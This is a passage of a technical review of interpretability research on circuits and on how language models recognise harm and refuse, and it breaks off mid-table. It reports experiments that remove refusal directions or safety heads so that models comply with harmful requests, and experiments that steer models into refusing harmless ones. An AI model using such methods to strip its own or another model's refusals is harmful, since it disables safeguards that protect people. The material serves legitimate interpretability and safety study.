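score = Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and jumps to 3 during the second. The gradient is 1 in the first step, when the activation doesn't change, and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives a score of 3 × ½ = 1.5. The new method gives a score of 0, because the output is insensitive to the activation when it changes. The researchers repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts each. The circuits their method found on different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

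The circuit found for a task can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues looked for a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts on verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. They tested whether the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues could solve this problem. Circuits for different templates shared more edges in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, which suggests that the sparser models may just reuse the same parts for more things.

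Wu and colleagues' argument relies mainly on overlap between circuits, which Makou and colleagues showed to be a poor guide to function. Transfer tests between the two groups of templates would be more convincing. Wu and colleagues report one such test, in which a circuit found on one prompt, when patched to encourage plural verbs, encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. The failed transfers in Rai and colleagues' study also support their argument, but 43 pairs transferred both ways, so a new variant doesn't always require a new circuit.

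### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if researchers fixed every problem with the scores, they might still find several circuits that pass, or several interpretations of a single circuit. This problem is called non-identifiability, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 with networks so small that they could check every candidate. According to a summary by Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained the networks on Boolean functions, which take true or false inputs and give a true or false output. The team found many circuits that made no errors, many interpretations of each circuit, and many algorithms that matched a network's internal states. The number grew rapidly with network size.

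A hand-made example shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. A network has to output 1 when exactly one of its inputs *a* and *b* is 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

If a hidden unit value of 1 means "true", h₁ computes "a and not b", h₂ computes "b and not a", and the output is true when either statement is true. If a value of 0 means "true", each hidden unit computes the negation of its statement, and the output is true when the two negations are not both true. Both accounts describe the network correctly and predict the same result for every intervention that sets a hidden unit to 0 or 1.

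Here the choice makes no practical difference, because the two accounts are translations of each other. It matters more for the cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. That transcoder also matched every output, but it wrongly predicted what happens when someone cuts the connection between the steps. When two explanations predict different results for an experiment, researchers can run it. Stronger tests would reduce the number of possible explanations, but they can't guarantee that only one is left.

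Méloux and colleagues' result is a serious objection if researchers want to find the one circuit for a task. Makou and colleagues' evidence suggests that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If researchers instead want to predict how a model will behave on new inputs or after an intervention, they can accept several equivalent circuits that make the same predictions. They would then have to describe the whole group, for example by repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur in most runs. They would also have to test the circuit edge by edge and on prompts unlike those they used to find it. Few published circuits have passed all of these tests.

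### How much to reverse engineer

Even small circuits are hard to confirm, which has led some researchers to lower their ambitions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely, and argued for this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team recommended starting from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on tasks with a checkable result, and trying the simplest method first. On this view, a probe that reliably detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows how the model computes the information the probe reads.

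Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer work, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding the mechanism helps researchers decide between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether a model is well-behaved or only appears to be. He also expected this understanding to carry over better to future models, and thought the field was getting better at finding simpler circuits that remain faithful.

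The 2026 studies support the pragmatic side on how much work circuit analysis takes. If a model handles the first and the eighth object in a list differently, a full account of even one task could require many circuits, each with its own tests. But simpler methods, such as probes and steering directions, can also work on the prompts that researchers tried and fail on new wordings, and their success rates don't explain why. Even a partial circuit might help by showing which step fails when someone rewords a request.

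## How a model gets from recognising harm to refusing

Most research on how language models refuse starts from the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that affects whether a chat model declines a request. Later studies separate two steps that this direction combines, recognising harm and producing a refusal, and have begun to show which layers carry out each.

### The refusal direction

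Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction. (A chat template is fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins.) For each layer and token position, they computed a difference of means:

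r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

In a made-up example with three dimensions, the two averages are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), so r is (3, 0, −1). The second entry is 0 because the two averages don't differ in that dimension. The researchers tested every r they had computed on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that changed refusal the most while changing the model's other behaviour the least.

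Removing the refusal direction from the residual stream mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

The yoga reply suggests that the direction does more than trigger a stock phrase, since the model also gave danger as its reason. Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their prompts can't settle the question because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the difference of means contains both harmfulness and refusal.

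Like any steering direction, the refusal direction is not yet a circuit. Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer and token position at once, so the experiment can't show where the model writes or reads it.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They studied Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B at two token positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template.

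At each position, they averaged the activations for correctly refused harmful requests and for correctly answered harmless ones. They then scored the unusual cases by which average they resembled more:

score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If a request has a similarity of 0.8 to the first average and 0.5 to the second, its score is 0.3, which puts it on the harmful or refused side. The unusual cases changed sides between the two positions:

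| Request | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | resembles refused harmful requests | resembles accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | resembles accepted harmless requests | resembles refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and at the end of the template they group by whether the model is about to refuse. The grouping by refusal appears in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. When the researchers left out the template tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 per cent.

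Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction from those at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals. Steering alone couldn't show whether the directions had different meanings, because both pushed the models towards refusal.

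The researchers designed a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. After a request such as how to kill the lights in a room, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

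This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of the request, since a direction that only caused refusals would not produce "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is a typical refusal word. A direction that promotes such words would keep the answer at "No" whether or not it also changed the judgement.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the models further to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction hardly changed, which supports the separation between recognising harm and refusing. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. This would make sense if many separate detectors of harm led to a common refusal mechanism.

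### Harm features upstream of refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether harm detectors affect refusal later in the computation. They used features from existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they selected the ten features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They then ranked these features by attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate each feature's effect on the output, and kept the top 20.

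They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the list for every category, and the researchers labelled these refusal features. They labelled the rest harm features, reasoning that a feature specific to a topic such as violence or drugs represents the subject of the request. In Llama, inhibiting the refusal features had a large effect on refusal, but inhibiting the harm features alone had little effect.

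To test the order of the two groups, they inhibited the harm features and measured how far the refusal features fell at the template tokens. If the refusal features had a total activation of 10 before and 5.2 after, the suppression would be 0.48. They also measured the drop in the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. As a control, they inhibited a random set with 100 times as many features:

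| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Drop in probability of "I", harm features | Drop in probability of "I", random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The harm features feed the refusal features, and about half of the refusal features' activation depends on them. However, Yeo and colleagues sorted the features by how many categories they appeared in, so a feature that detects every kind of harm would have ended up in the refusal group. They also began with features that resemble the refusal direction, and their search left out harm features that point in other directions. Because they used only residual stream features, the results don't show which heads or MLP layers connect the two groups.

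### Two paths to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues show a similar sequence in a commercial model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, and the model declined. In the graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. The danger features activate features for harmful requests in general, which in turn activate refusal features at the start of the assistant's reply.

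The general features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific harms. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model forms these general features during post-training by combining features for specific harms that it learned in pretraining. On this account, post-training connects the model's existing knowledge of what is dangerous to a new response, refusal.

Haiku also declines questions it can't answer, but by a different path. Some features are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, and by default these switch on a group of "can't answer" features. When the question is about someone the model recognises, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known entity" features suppress this group and the model answers. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppressed the default and the model declined. They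 then activated the known-entity features artificially, and the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

This path can also explain some of the model's mistakes. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The mechanism seems to rely on recognising a name rather than having the answer, and Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model could not recall a correct title.

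Recognising harm triggers a refusal, but recognising a familiar entity suppresses one, so a test that looks only for components that cause refusal when active would miss the known-entity features.

### Withholding an answer without refusing

In a November 2025 update from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a case in which refusal features changed Haiku's answers without producing a refusal. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

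They considered three explanations. Two didn't fit the evidence, which left interference with the heads that normally attend to the right option and copy its letter. The statement didn't seem to have changed which answer the model represented as correct, because the "correct answer" feature, though weaker than before, was still more active on the right option in 93 per cent of cases. If the model had selected the right option and reversed it in a late layer, these heads would still have attended to the right option, but they often attended to the wrong one.

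The researchers traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which usually fires when the assistant detects harm and offers a safer alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, this feature in the queries combines with "harm detection" features in the keys and lowers the attention score. For one such head, the strength of this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature hardly interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

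Suppose an attention head gives the correct option a score of 5 and the wrong one a score of 2. If harm detection is stronger on the correct option, the interaction might subtract 4 from its score and 0.5 from the other, leaving 1 and 1.5. The head would then attend more to the wrong option, even though the signal for the correct answer was still present.

Inhibiting the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Changing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is strong evidence that the effect passes through attention. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, as expected, because it lowers that option's score too. But weakening harm detection on the right option did not consistently help. The researchers suggest that harm detection is spread across several features, and they also found interactions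 with the part of the activation that their features do not reconstruct.

The accuracy of 48.1 per cent is about what guessing would give on questions with two options, whereas a model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero. The result therefore looks more like disrupted answer selection than deliberate deception, although an average could hide a mixture of both. The base model still scored 100 per cent with the harmful statements, so the effect depends on post-training. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary.

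### Measuring recognition and refusal layer by layer

This evidence suggests that models recognise harm first and refuse later, but most of it comes from a few models and doesn't separate attention from MLP layers. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of layer in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones with closely matching sentences.

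They measured recognition with linear probes, trained separately on the output each attention and MLP layer adds to the residual stream. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. They also measured whether adding a layer's output made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream. A layer can score high on the first measure but not the second if it only repeats information already in the stream.

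For refusal, they chose eight words that tend to open a refusal, including "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", and eight that tend to open a helpful answer, including "Sure", "Here" and "First". They applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, which gives a logit for every word at that point. The refusal evidence score compares the two lists:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

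The refusal writing score of an attention or MLP layer is the change in refusal evidence when the layer's output is added to the residual stream. To find writing that responds to harm, Weng and colleagues subtract the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

Here is a made-up example for one MLP layer, with two words in each list:

| Prompt and point in the model | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | Refusal evidence |
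|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before the layer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Harmful, after the layer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless, before the layer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Harmless, after the layer | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

In the first row, the refusal words give log(e² + e¹) = 2.31 and the compliance words give log(e³ + e²) = 3.31, a difference of −1. The layer's writing score is 3 − (−1) = 4 on the harmful prompt and −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5 on the harmless one, so its harm-selective writing is 4 − (−0.5) = 4.5. Refusal evidence of 3 means the refusal words together are about 20 times as probable as the compliance words.

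### Early attention and late MLP layers

In all 36 models, probes on attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than probes on MLP outputs, on average across layers. The gap was largest in early layers. Attention also made the two groups easier to separate in the residual stream, again mostly in early layers, whereas MLP layers added almost nothing or slightly reduced the separation. The MLP outputs contained information about harm, but that information may already have been in the residual stream that the MLP layers read from.

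In all 18 post-trained models, MLP layers wrote more harm-selective refusal evidence in total than attention layers did, with the largest contributions near the end of the network. Post-training raised the MLP total in every pair and the attention total in 12 of 18. Post-training did not systematically improve the harm probes.

| Measure | MLP, base | MLP, post-trained | Attention, base | Attention, post-trained |
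|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative writing as a proportion of positive | 0.78 | 0.32 | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Positive writing compared with random word lists | 1.10 | 4.20 | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Median share of positive writing in the last quarter of layers | 23.01% | 63.86% | – | – |

The first row shows how much the layers cancel one another out. After post-training, the attention layers still removed more refusal evidence than they added. The second row is a check on whether MLP layers simply have large effects on all words. The base models' value of 1.10 means their MLP layers wrote about as strongly to random word lists as to the refusal lists.

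The last row is the most striking result, since a quarter of the layers would supply 25 per cent of the writing if it were spread evenly. It is also the least secure. The post-trained models received their chat templates in this comparison, and the base models were measured at the last token of their input, so the difference reflects the format of the prompt as well as the training. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on six pairs with identical plain text and the same token position:

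| Model | Total MLP writing, base | Total MLP writing, post-trained | Late share, base | Late share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Total refusal writing in MLP layers rose in all six pairs, but the share from late layers rose in only two. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen refusal writing in these layers. Whether it also moves the writing to later layers depends on the model and the prompt format.

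The writing score also treats every layer's output as if it were already in the form of words. Suppose an attention head in a middle layer writes the refusal direction, and a late MLP layer turns that direction into "I" and "Sorry". The score would attribute nearly all the writing to the MLP layer, although the head's output had already determined the response. A high score in late MLP layers therefore shows where a refusal becomes visible as words, which may be later than the layer that determines it.

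### The start of the answer

Weng and colleagues also studied six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. Probes detected harmfulness above chance at every position sampled, though the signal weakened during the reasoning and recovered at the start of the answer. MLP refusal writing stayed weak at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median at that point was still 13.94, compared with −1.47 for attention, so the jump doesn't depend on the model having reasoned first.

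The researchers interpret this as a delay, in which the model keeps recognising harm but does not produce a refusal until it answers. However, the score would show much the same pattern even if the refusal were determined early in the model's reasoning. The score tracks when the opening words of a refusal become likely, which is almost certain to be at the start of the answer, because words like "Sorry" and "Sure" are seldom likely in the middle of an argument.

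### Restoring the MLP outputs

To test whether the two steps are connected, Weng and colleagues first took matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and swapped one layer's output between them at the last position before the answer. Replacing an attention output from a harmless prompt with one from a harmful prompt generally raised the final refusal evidence, but had little effect on the contribution from the MLP layer right after it. Replacing an MLP output raised both. Attention seems to influence refusal through several later MLP layers rather than the nearest one.

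The main experiment combined the two kinds of intervention, using 100 prompt pairs in each of seven setups (four models, three of them tested with and without reasoning):

1. Run the model normally and record the refusal evidence at the end.
2. Run it again with the outputs of selected attention layers taken from the matching prompt.
3. Repeat step 2, but restore the original outputs of selected MLP layers, most of them later.

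If the refusal evidence is −2 in the first run, 3 in the second and −0.5 in the third, the attention change had an effect of 5, and restoring the MLP outputs removed 3.5 of it, or 70 per cent. The real figures, without reasoning, were:

| Model | Effect removed, harmful into harmless | Effect removed, harmless into harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | no clear attention effect |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 69% |
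| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19% | 11% |

The replies changed as well. Gemma 4 refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts normally, 58 after the attention change, and 16 once the MLP outputs were restored. For Qwen3 8B, the numbers were 11, 39 and 14. With reasoning switched on, neither step had much effect on how often the models refused harmless prompts.

Restoring any later part of a model could undo some of an earlier change, so the effect of restoring MLP outputs must be compared with that of restoring attention outputs. In three of the models, the researchers chose the layers on 50 prompt pairs and tested them on the other 50. Restoring MLP outputs removed 27 per cent of the effect in Llama, 79 per cent in Qwen3 and 83 per cent in Gemma 4. Restoring attention outputs in the same layers increased the effect by 15 per cent in Llama and 35 per cent in Qwen3, and removed 19 per cent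 of it in Gemma 4. This supports a path from attention to later MLP layers in these models.

The experiment is less precise about which layers are involved. In Gemma 4, restoring randomly chosen later MLP layers removed 74 and 84 per cent of the effect in the two directions, nearly as much as restoring the selected layers did. In Qwen3, restoring random layers removed about 30 per cent, less than half as much as restoring the selected ones. The interventions establish two stages of processing and a connection between them, but because they replaced a layer's whole output, they don't show which heads detect the harm or which neurons produce the refusal.

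Weng and colleagues combined an attention score for recognising harm and an MLP score for writing refusal in a tool called Sentinel. Recognition scores were lowest for harmless prompts the model answered, higher for harmless prompts it wrongly refused, and highest for plainly harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests still resemble harmless ones at the end of the instruction. Both findings can hold, because a score can be higher than usual for a harmless prompt and still be on the harmless side.

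Before the model answers, Sentinel uses both scores to decide whether to add a reminder to be careful, to be helpful, or both. Averaged over eight models and three kinds of error, the error rate was 30 per cent with both scores, 35 per cent with the writing score alone and 38 per cent with the recognition score alone. The two scores therefore contain partly different information.

### What a list of refusal words can miss

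Several of these studies measure refusal using words their researchers chose. Weng and colleagues tested how much their own choice mattered in three models by trying the word "I" alone and two lists of words that were common in each model's actual refusals but not in its other replies. Post-training raised total MLP writing with every list, and the MLP layers wrote more than the attention layers in 11 of 12 combinations of model and list. The exception was Qwen3 8B with the longest of the new lists, where the attention layers wrote slightly more (7.73 to 7.16).

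The main results therefore don't depend on one list, but all the lists have the same basic limits. "I" can begin a refusal ("I can't help with that") or an agreement ("I'd be glad to"). A model can also decline politely without any of the usual words, or begin an answer and withhold the important part. In the harm pressure study, a refusal feature caused Haiku to choose the wrong letter, but its response contained nothing that a word list would count as a refusal.

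A list of English refusal openings would also miss refusals in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses a separate set of refusal words for each language, taken from the words that most often begin a model's replies to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones.

Checking the whole reply for stock phrases helps only partly. Arditi and colleagues did this, and added a second model to classify whether the reply was harmful, because a reply without a refusal phrase may still be incoherent. Yeo and colleagues found that such classifiers can also label incoherent replies as safe. The choice of measure also affects which circuit a search finds. A search that scores components by their effect on "I" will find the ones that produce that word, whether or not they determine the refusal.

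### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

Many replies in which a model declines because it doesn't know the answer also begin with "I". In Haiku, these refusals start from different features than safety refusals do. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the two kinds of refusal have in common in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used the standard version of each model and a version they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

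The researchers wrote 213 groups of four prompts, and the prompts in each group share a topic and form. For example, all four might ask for a phone number. One asks about someone who doesn't exist, which the model can't answer, and another asks about a real person whose number is private. Each of these two prompts has a control that the model can and should answer. In every group they kept, all six models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls.

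Subtracting the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts gave one direction for ignorance and one for safety. The two directions were most alike at a layer between a quarter and half of the way through the network, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part that the two share and a part specific to one type. With both directions scaled to length 1, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers sound like additional evidence, but they follow from the similarity. If the cosine is c, the lengths must be:

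shared = √((1 + c)/2), specific = √((1 − c)/2)

If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.79, each has a component of 0.95 along their shared direction and 0.32 perpendicular to it, which is its specific part. The probes provide a more independent check. A probe along the shared direction beat a control with shuffled labels by about 0.45, where a perfect probe would beat chance by 0.5. A probe on the specific parts beat its control by only about 0.11.

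The overlap was lopsided. The researchers trained a probe to separate one type of refusal from its controls and tested it on the other type:

| Models | Trained on safety, tested on ignorance | Trained on ignorance, tested on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, standard and further trained | 85%, 85% | 59%, 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard and further trained | 81%, 85% | 58%, 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard and further trained | 86%, 86% | 59%, 60% |

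Guessing would give 50 per cent. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction captures more of what the two types of refusal share, while the ignorance probe relies on something more specific. They propose that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason develops in later layers, as uncertainty in one type and as safety and policy in the other.

The choice of prompts may be a simpler explanation for part of the asymmetry. Many of the topics are sensitive, including personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so a request for a fictional person's phone number may look like a privacy violation as well as an impossible question. A safety probe would then work on both types. A probe trained on the ignorance prompts could succeed by detecting invented names, which would not help it with real people. Questions about obscure facts that are not sensitive, like the one about Michael Batkin,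 would better test whether the two types share a mechanism.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and likewise finds that they differ in part. Each category has its own direction. Refusals for safety or content policy are more similar to one another than to refusals made because a task is beyond the model's abilities or the request is unclear. Yet steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing what it should answer. The paper attributes this to a core of learned features that all categories share, with further features for each category that affect the style of the refusal.

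These shared features can be consistent with the separate paths in Haiku. One path can start from features that respond to harm and the other from features that respond to an unfamiliar name, and the two can still meet before the output, where both have to produce a reply that declines. The comparisons of directions can show that the paths meet, but finding where would require tracing the edges from each group of features.

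## Attempts to isolate a refusal circuit

Swapping the outputs of whole layers shows that attention can affect refusal through later MLP layers, but identifying a circuit requires finding smaller components and the connections between them. Researchers have proposed several candidate sets of components, ranging from six attention heads in one model to about ten thousand neurons in another. They tested these sets in very different ways, so the results are hard to compare directly.

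### Refusal heads and safety heads

An early patching experiment on Llama 2 Chat 7B used 16 requests for how to make something dangerous and 16 for how to make something harmless, such as a pie. The researchers patched activations from the dangerous requests into the harmless ones and measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Patching early layers at the object's position had a strong effect, as expected, because it replaces the object itself. Patching layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the chat template, just after the instruction, also had a strong effect. With a patch there in layer 9, the model still identified the request as one about making a pie, but refused it and called pies harmful.

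Most of this signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Patching six of them made the model warn about harmful ingredients, but it refused outright only when the researchers doubled the heads' contribution. They did not test whether removing these heads would stop the model from refusing a dangerous request.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that, over 40 pairs of malicious and benign prompts, patching had its largest effect in middle layers at the tokens immediately after the harmful word. The effect weakened towards the end of the prompt, so researchers who examine only the last token would miss where it is strongest.

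In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablated attention heads one at a time in models including Llama 2 Chat 7B and Vicuna 7B, and scored each head by how much removing it affected the model's safety. They then used a search algorithm to find groups of heads whose joint removal made the model less safe. Removing these "safety heads" had little effect on helpfulness. Models trained from the same base model shared some safety heads, which suggests that pretraining partly determines which heads become safety heads. These scores identify heads that affect safety, but they don't show the order in which the heads act or which later parts of the model depend on them.

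The same is true of the heads that Son and colleagues found when they compared refusals from ignorance with refusals for safety. They selected the five heads whose OV circuits wrote most strongly along the direction shared by both types. Removing these heads weakened the shared signal more than removing random heads did, and patching them into control prompts strengthened it. The top heads were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but were spread over early and middle layers in Gemma. The researchers say these results do not establish a complete causal circuit.

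### The gate and the amplifiers in Qwen3-8B

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) tests whether later attention heads depend on an earlier one. It builds on a companion study of four models that answered politically sensitive questions very differently. Qwen2.5 7B produced propaganda in 94 per cent of cases, while GLM-4 9B gave accurate answers in 88 per cent. Yet probes could identify sensitive questions in all four models with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy, even in categories the probes had not been trained on. Frank concludes that detecting a sensitive question does not by itself explain how a model replies, and looks for the heads that connect detection to the reply.

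The most detailed case is Qwen3-8B, and it concerns political censorship rather than dangerous requests. The 120 contrast pairs include "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". In the proposed circuit, a signal that the question is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16. A "gate" head, L17.H17 (head 17 in layer 17), reads the sensitive content, and "amplifier" heads in layers 22 and 23 strengthen the signal towards refusal. The search had four steps:

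1. **Attribution.** Frank computed the direct logit attribution of all 1,152 heads, comparing refusal words with the first meaningful word of the control answer. Heads near the output ranked highest. L17.H17 came 149th on an initial set of 24 pairs and 292nd on all 120, and contributed less than 1 per cent of the total.
2. **Ablation along one direction.** The next test pushed each candidate head's output back along the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. L22.H7 had the largest effect, and L17.H17 came sixth. The push was five times the size of the component, so a component of 1 became −4. This reverses the signal instead of just removing it, and may put the head in a state that it never normally reaches.
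3. **Interchange.** The ten highest-ranked heads from step 2 went through an interchange test in both directions.
4. **Knockout.** Frank set the output of L17.H17 to zero and measured the attribution of six later heads again.

The interchange test uses the text that the model would write after the control prompt. Let ℓ be the model's average loss per token on that text, which is low when the model finds the text likely. The gap G between the two prompts sets the scale:

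G = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control)

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, head swapped in from control)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, head swapped in from sensitive) − ℓ(control)] / G

For example, if the loss is 3.0 on the sensitive prompt and 1.0 on the control, G is 2.0. If a swap lowers the loss on the sensitive prompt to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5 per cent. If the reverse swap raises the loss on the control to 1.04, the head's sufficiency is 2 per cent.

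L17.H17 had a necessity of 1.13 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.34 per cent. Frank multiplied the two raw effects, then recomputed the product 10,000 times with the signs of the effects flipped at random from pair to pair. None of these products was as large as the original. The effect is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but it is tiny.

The attention patterns fit the proposed roles. On sensitive prompts, L17.H17 attends mainly to the sensitive word, while on controls it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, as expected if an earlier head had already moved the relevant information there.

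The knockout is the most direct evidence of a connection. These are the changes in each later head's contribution to the refusal words once the gate is gone:

| Later head | Change in contribution |
|---|---|
| L22.H7 | −0.028 |
| L23.H2 | −0.020 |
| L22.H5 | −0.006 |
| L22.H4 | −0.004 |
| L23.H3 | −0.002 |
| L22.H6 | +0.018 |

Five of the six fell and one rose. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate, L17.H17, reduced the later contributions by 10.5 per cent on average. Removing one of ten random heads at a similar depth reduced them by 3.9 per cent on average and 7.7 per cent at most. The later heads seem to depend on L17.H17 in particular, but they keep most of their signal without it.

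### Subject matter, MLP layers and untested heads

The interchange test's scale measures how likely the model is to give the control answer. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen Square even in a model with no censorship, so a head that only carried the subject of the question could score above zero in both directions. The random comparison can't reveal this problem. Such a head would also attend to the sensitive word, as L17.H17 does. The knockout is less affected because it measures refusal words, though it still compares them with the first word of the control answer. Testing pairs of harmless questions on different subjects would show how much of the gate's effect is related to censorship.

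How often Qwen refused is also unclear. Automated judges counted only 9 refusals among its answers to the 120 sensitive questions, and 8 of them came from the eight questions about Tiananmen Square. Two people who read outputs from a separate run counted 22 and 44. Qwen gave factual, slanted or evasive answers to most of the questions. The circuit might therefore describe a general response to sensitive topics more than refusal.

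Frank ran the interchange test on only 10 of the 1,152 heads, so one of the others could be a stronger gate. The MLP layers accounted for about 23 per cent of the direct attribution on the full set of prompts and about 61 per cent on prompts about a single topic. In a separate test along the direction that marks sensitive prompts, the most important MLP layers had larger effects than the gate. This fits the evidence that MLP layers contribute much of a refusal, but Frank did not break these layers down into features.

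### From the internal signal to the reply

Frank repeated the four steps in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, and found gates at different locations:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that fell after knockout |
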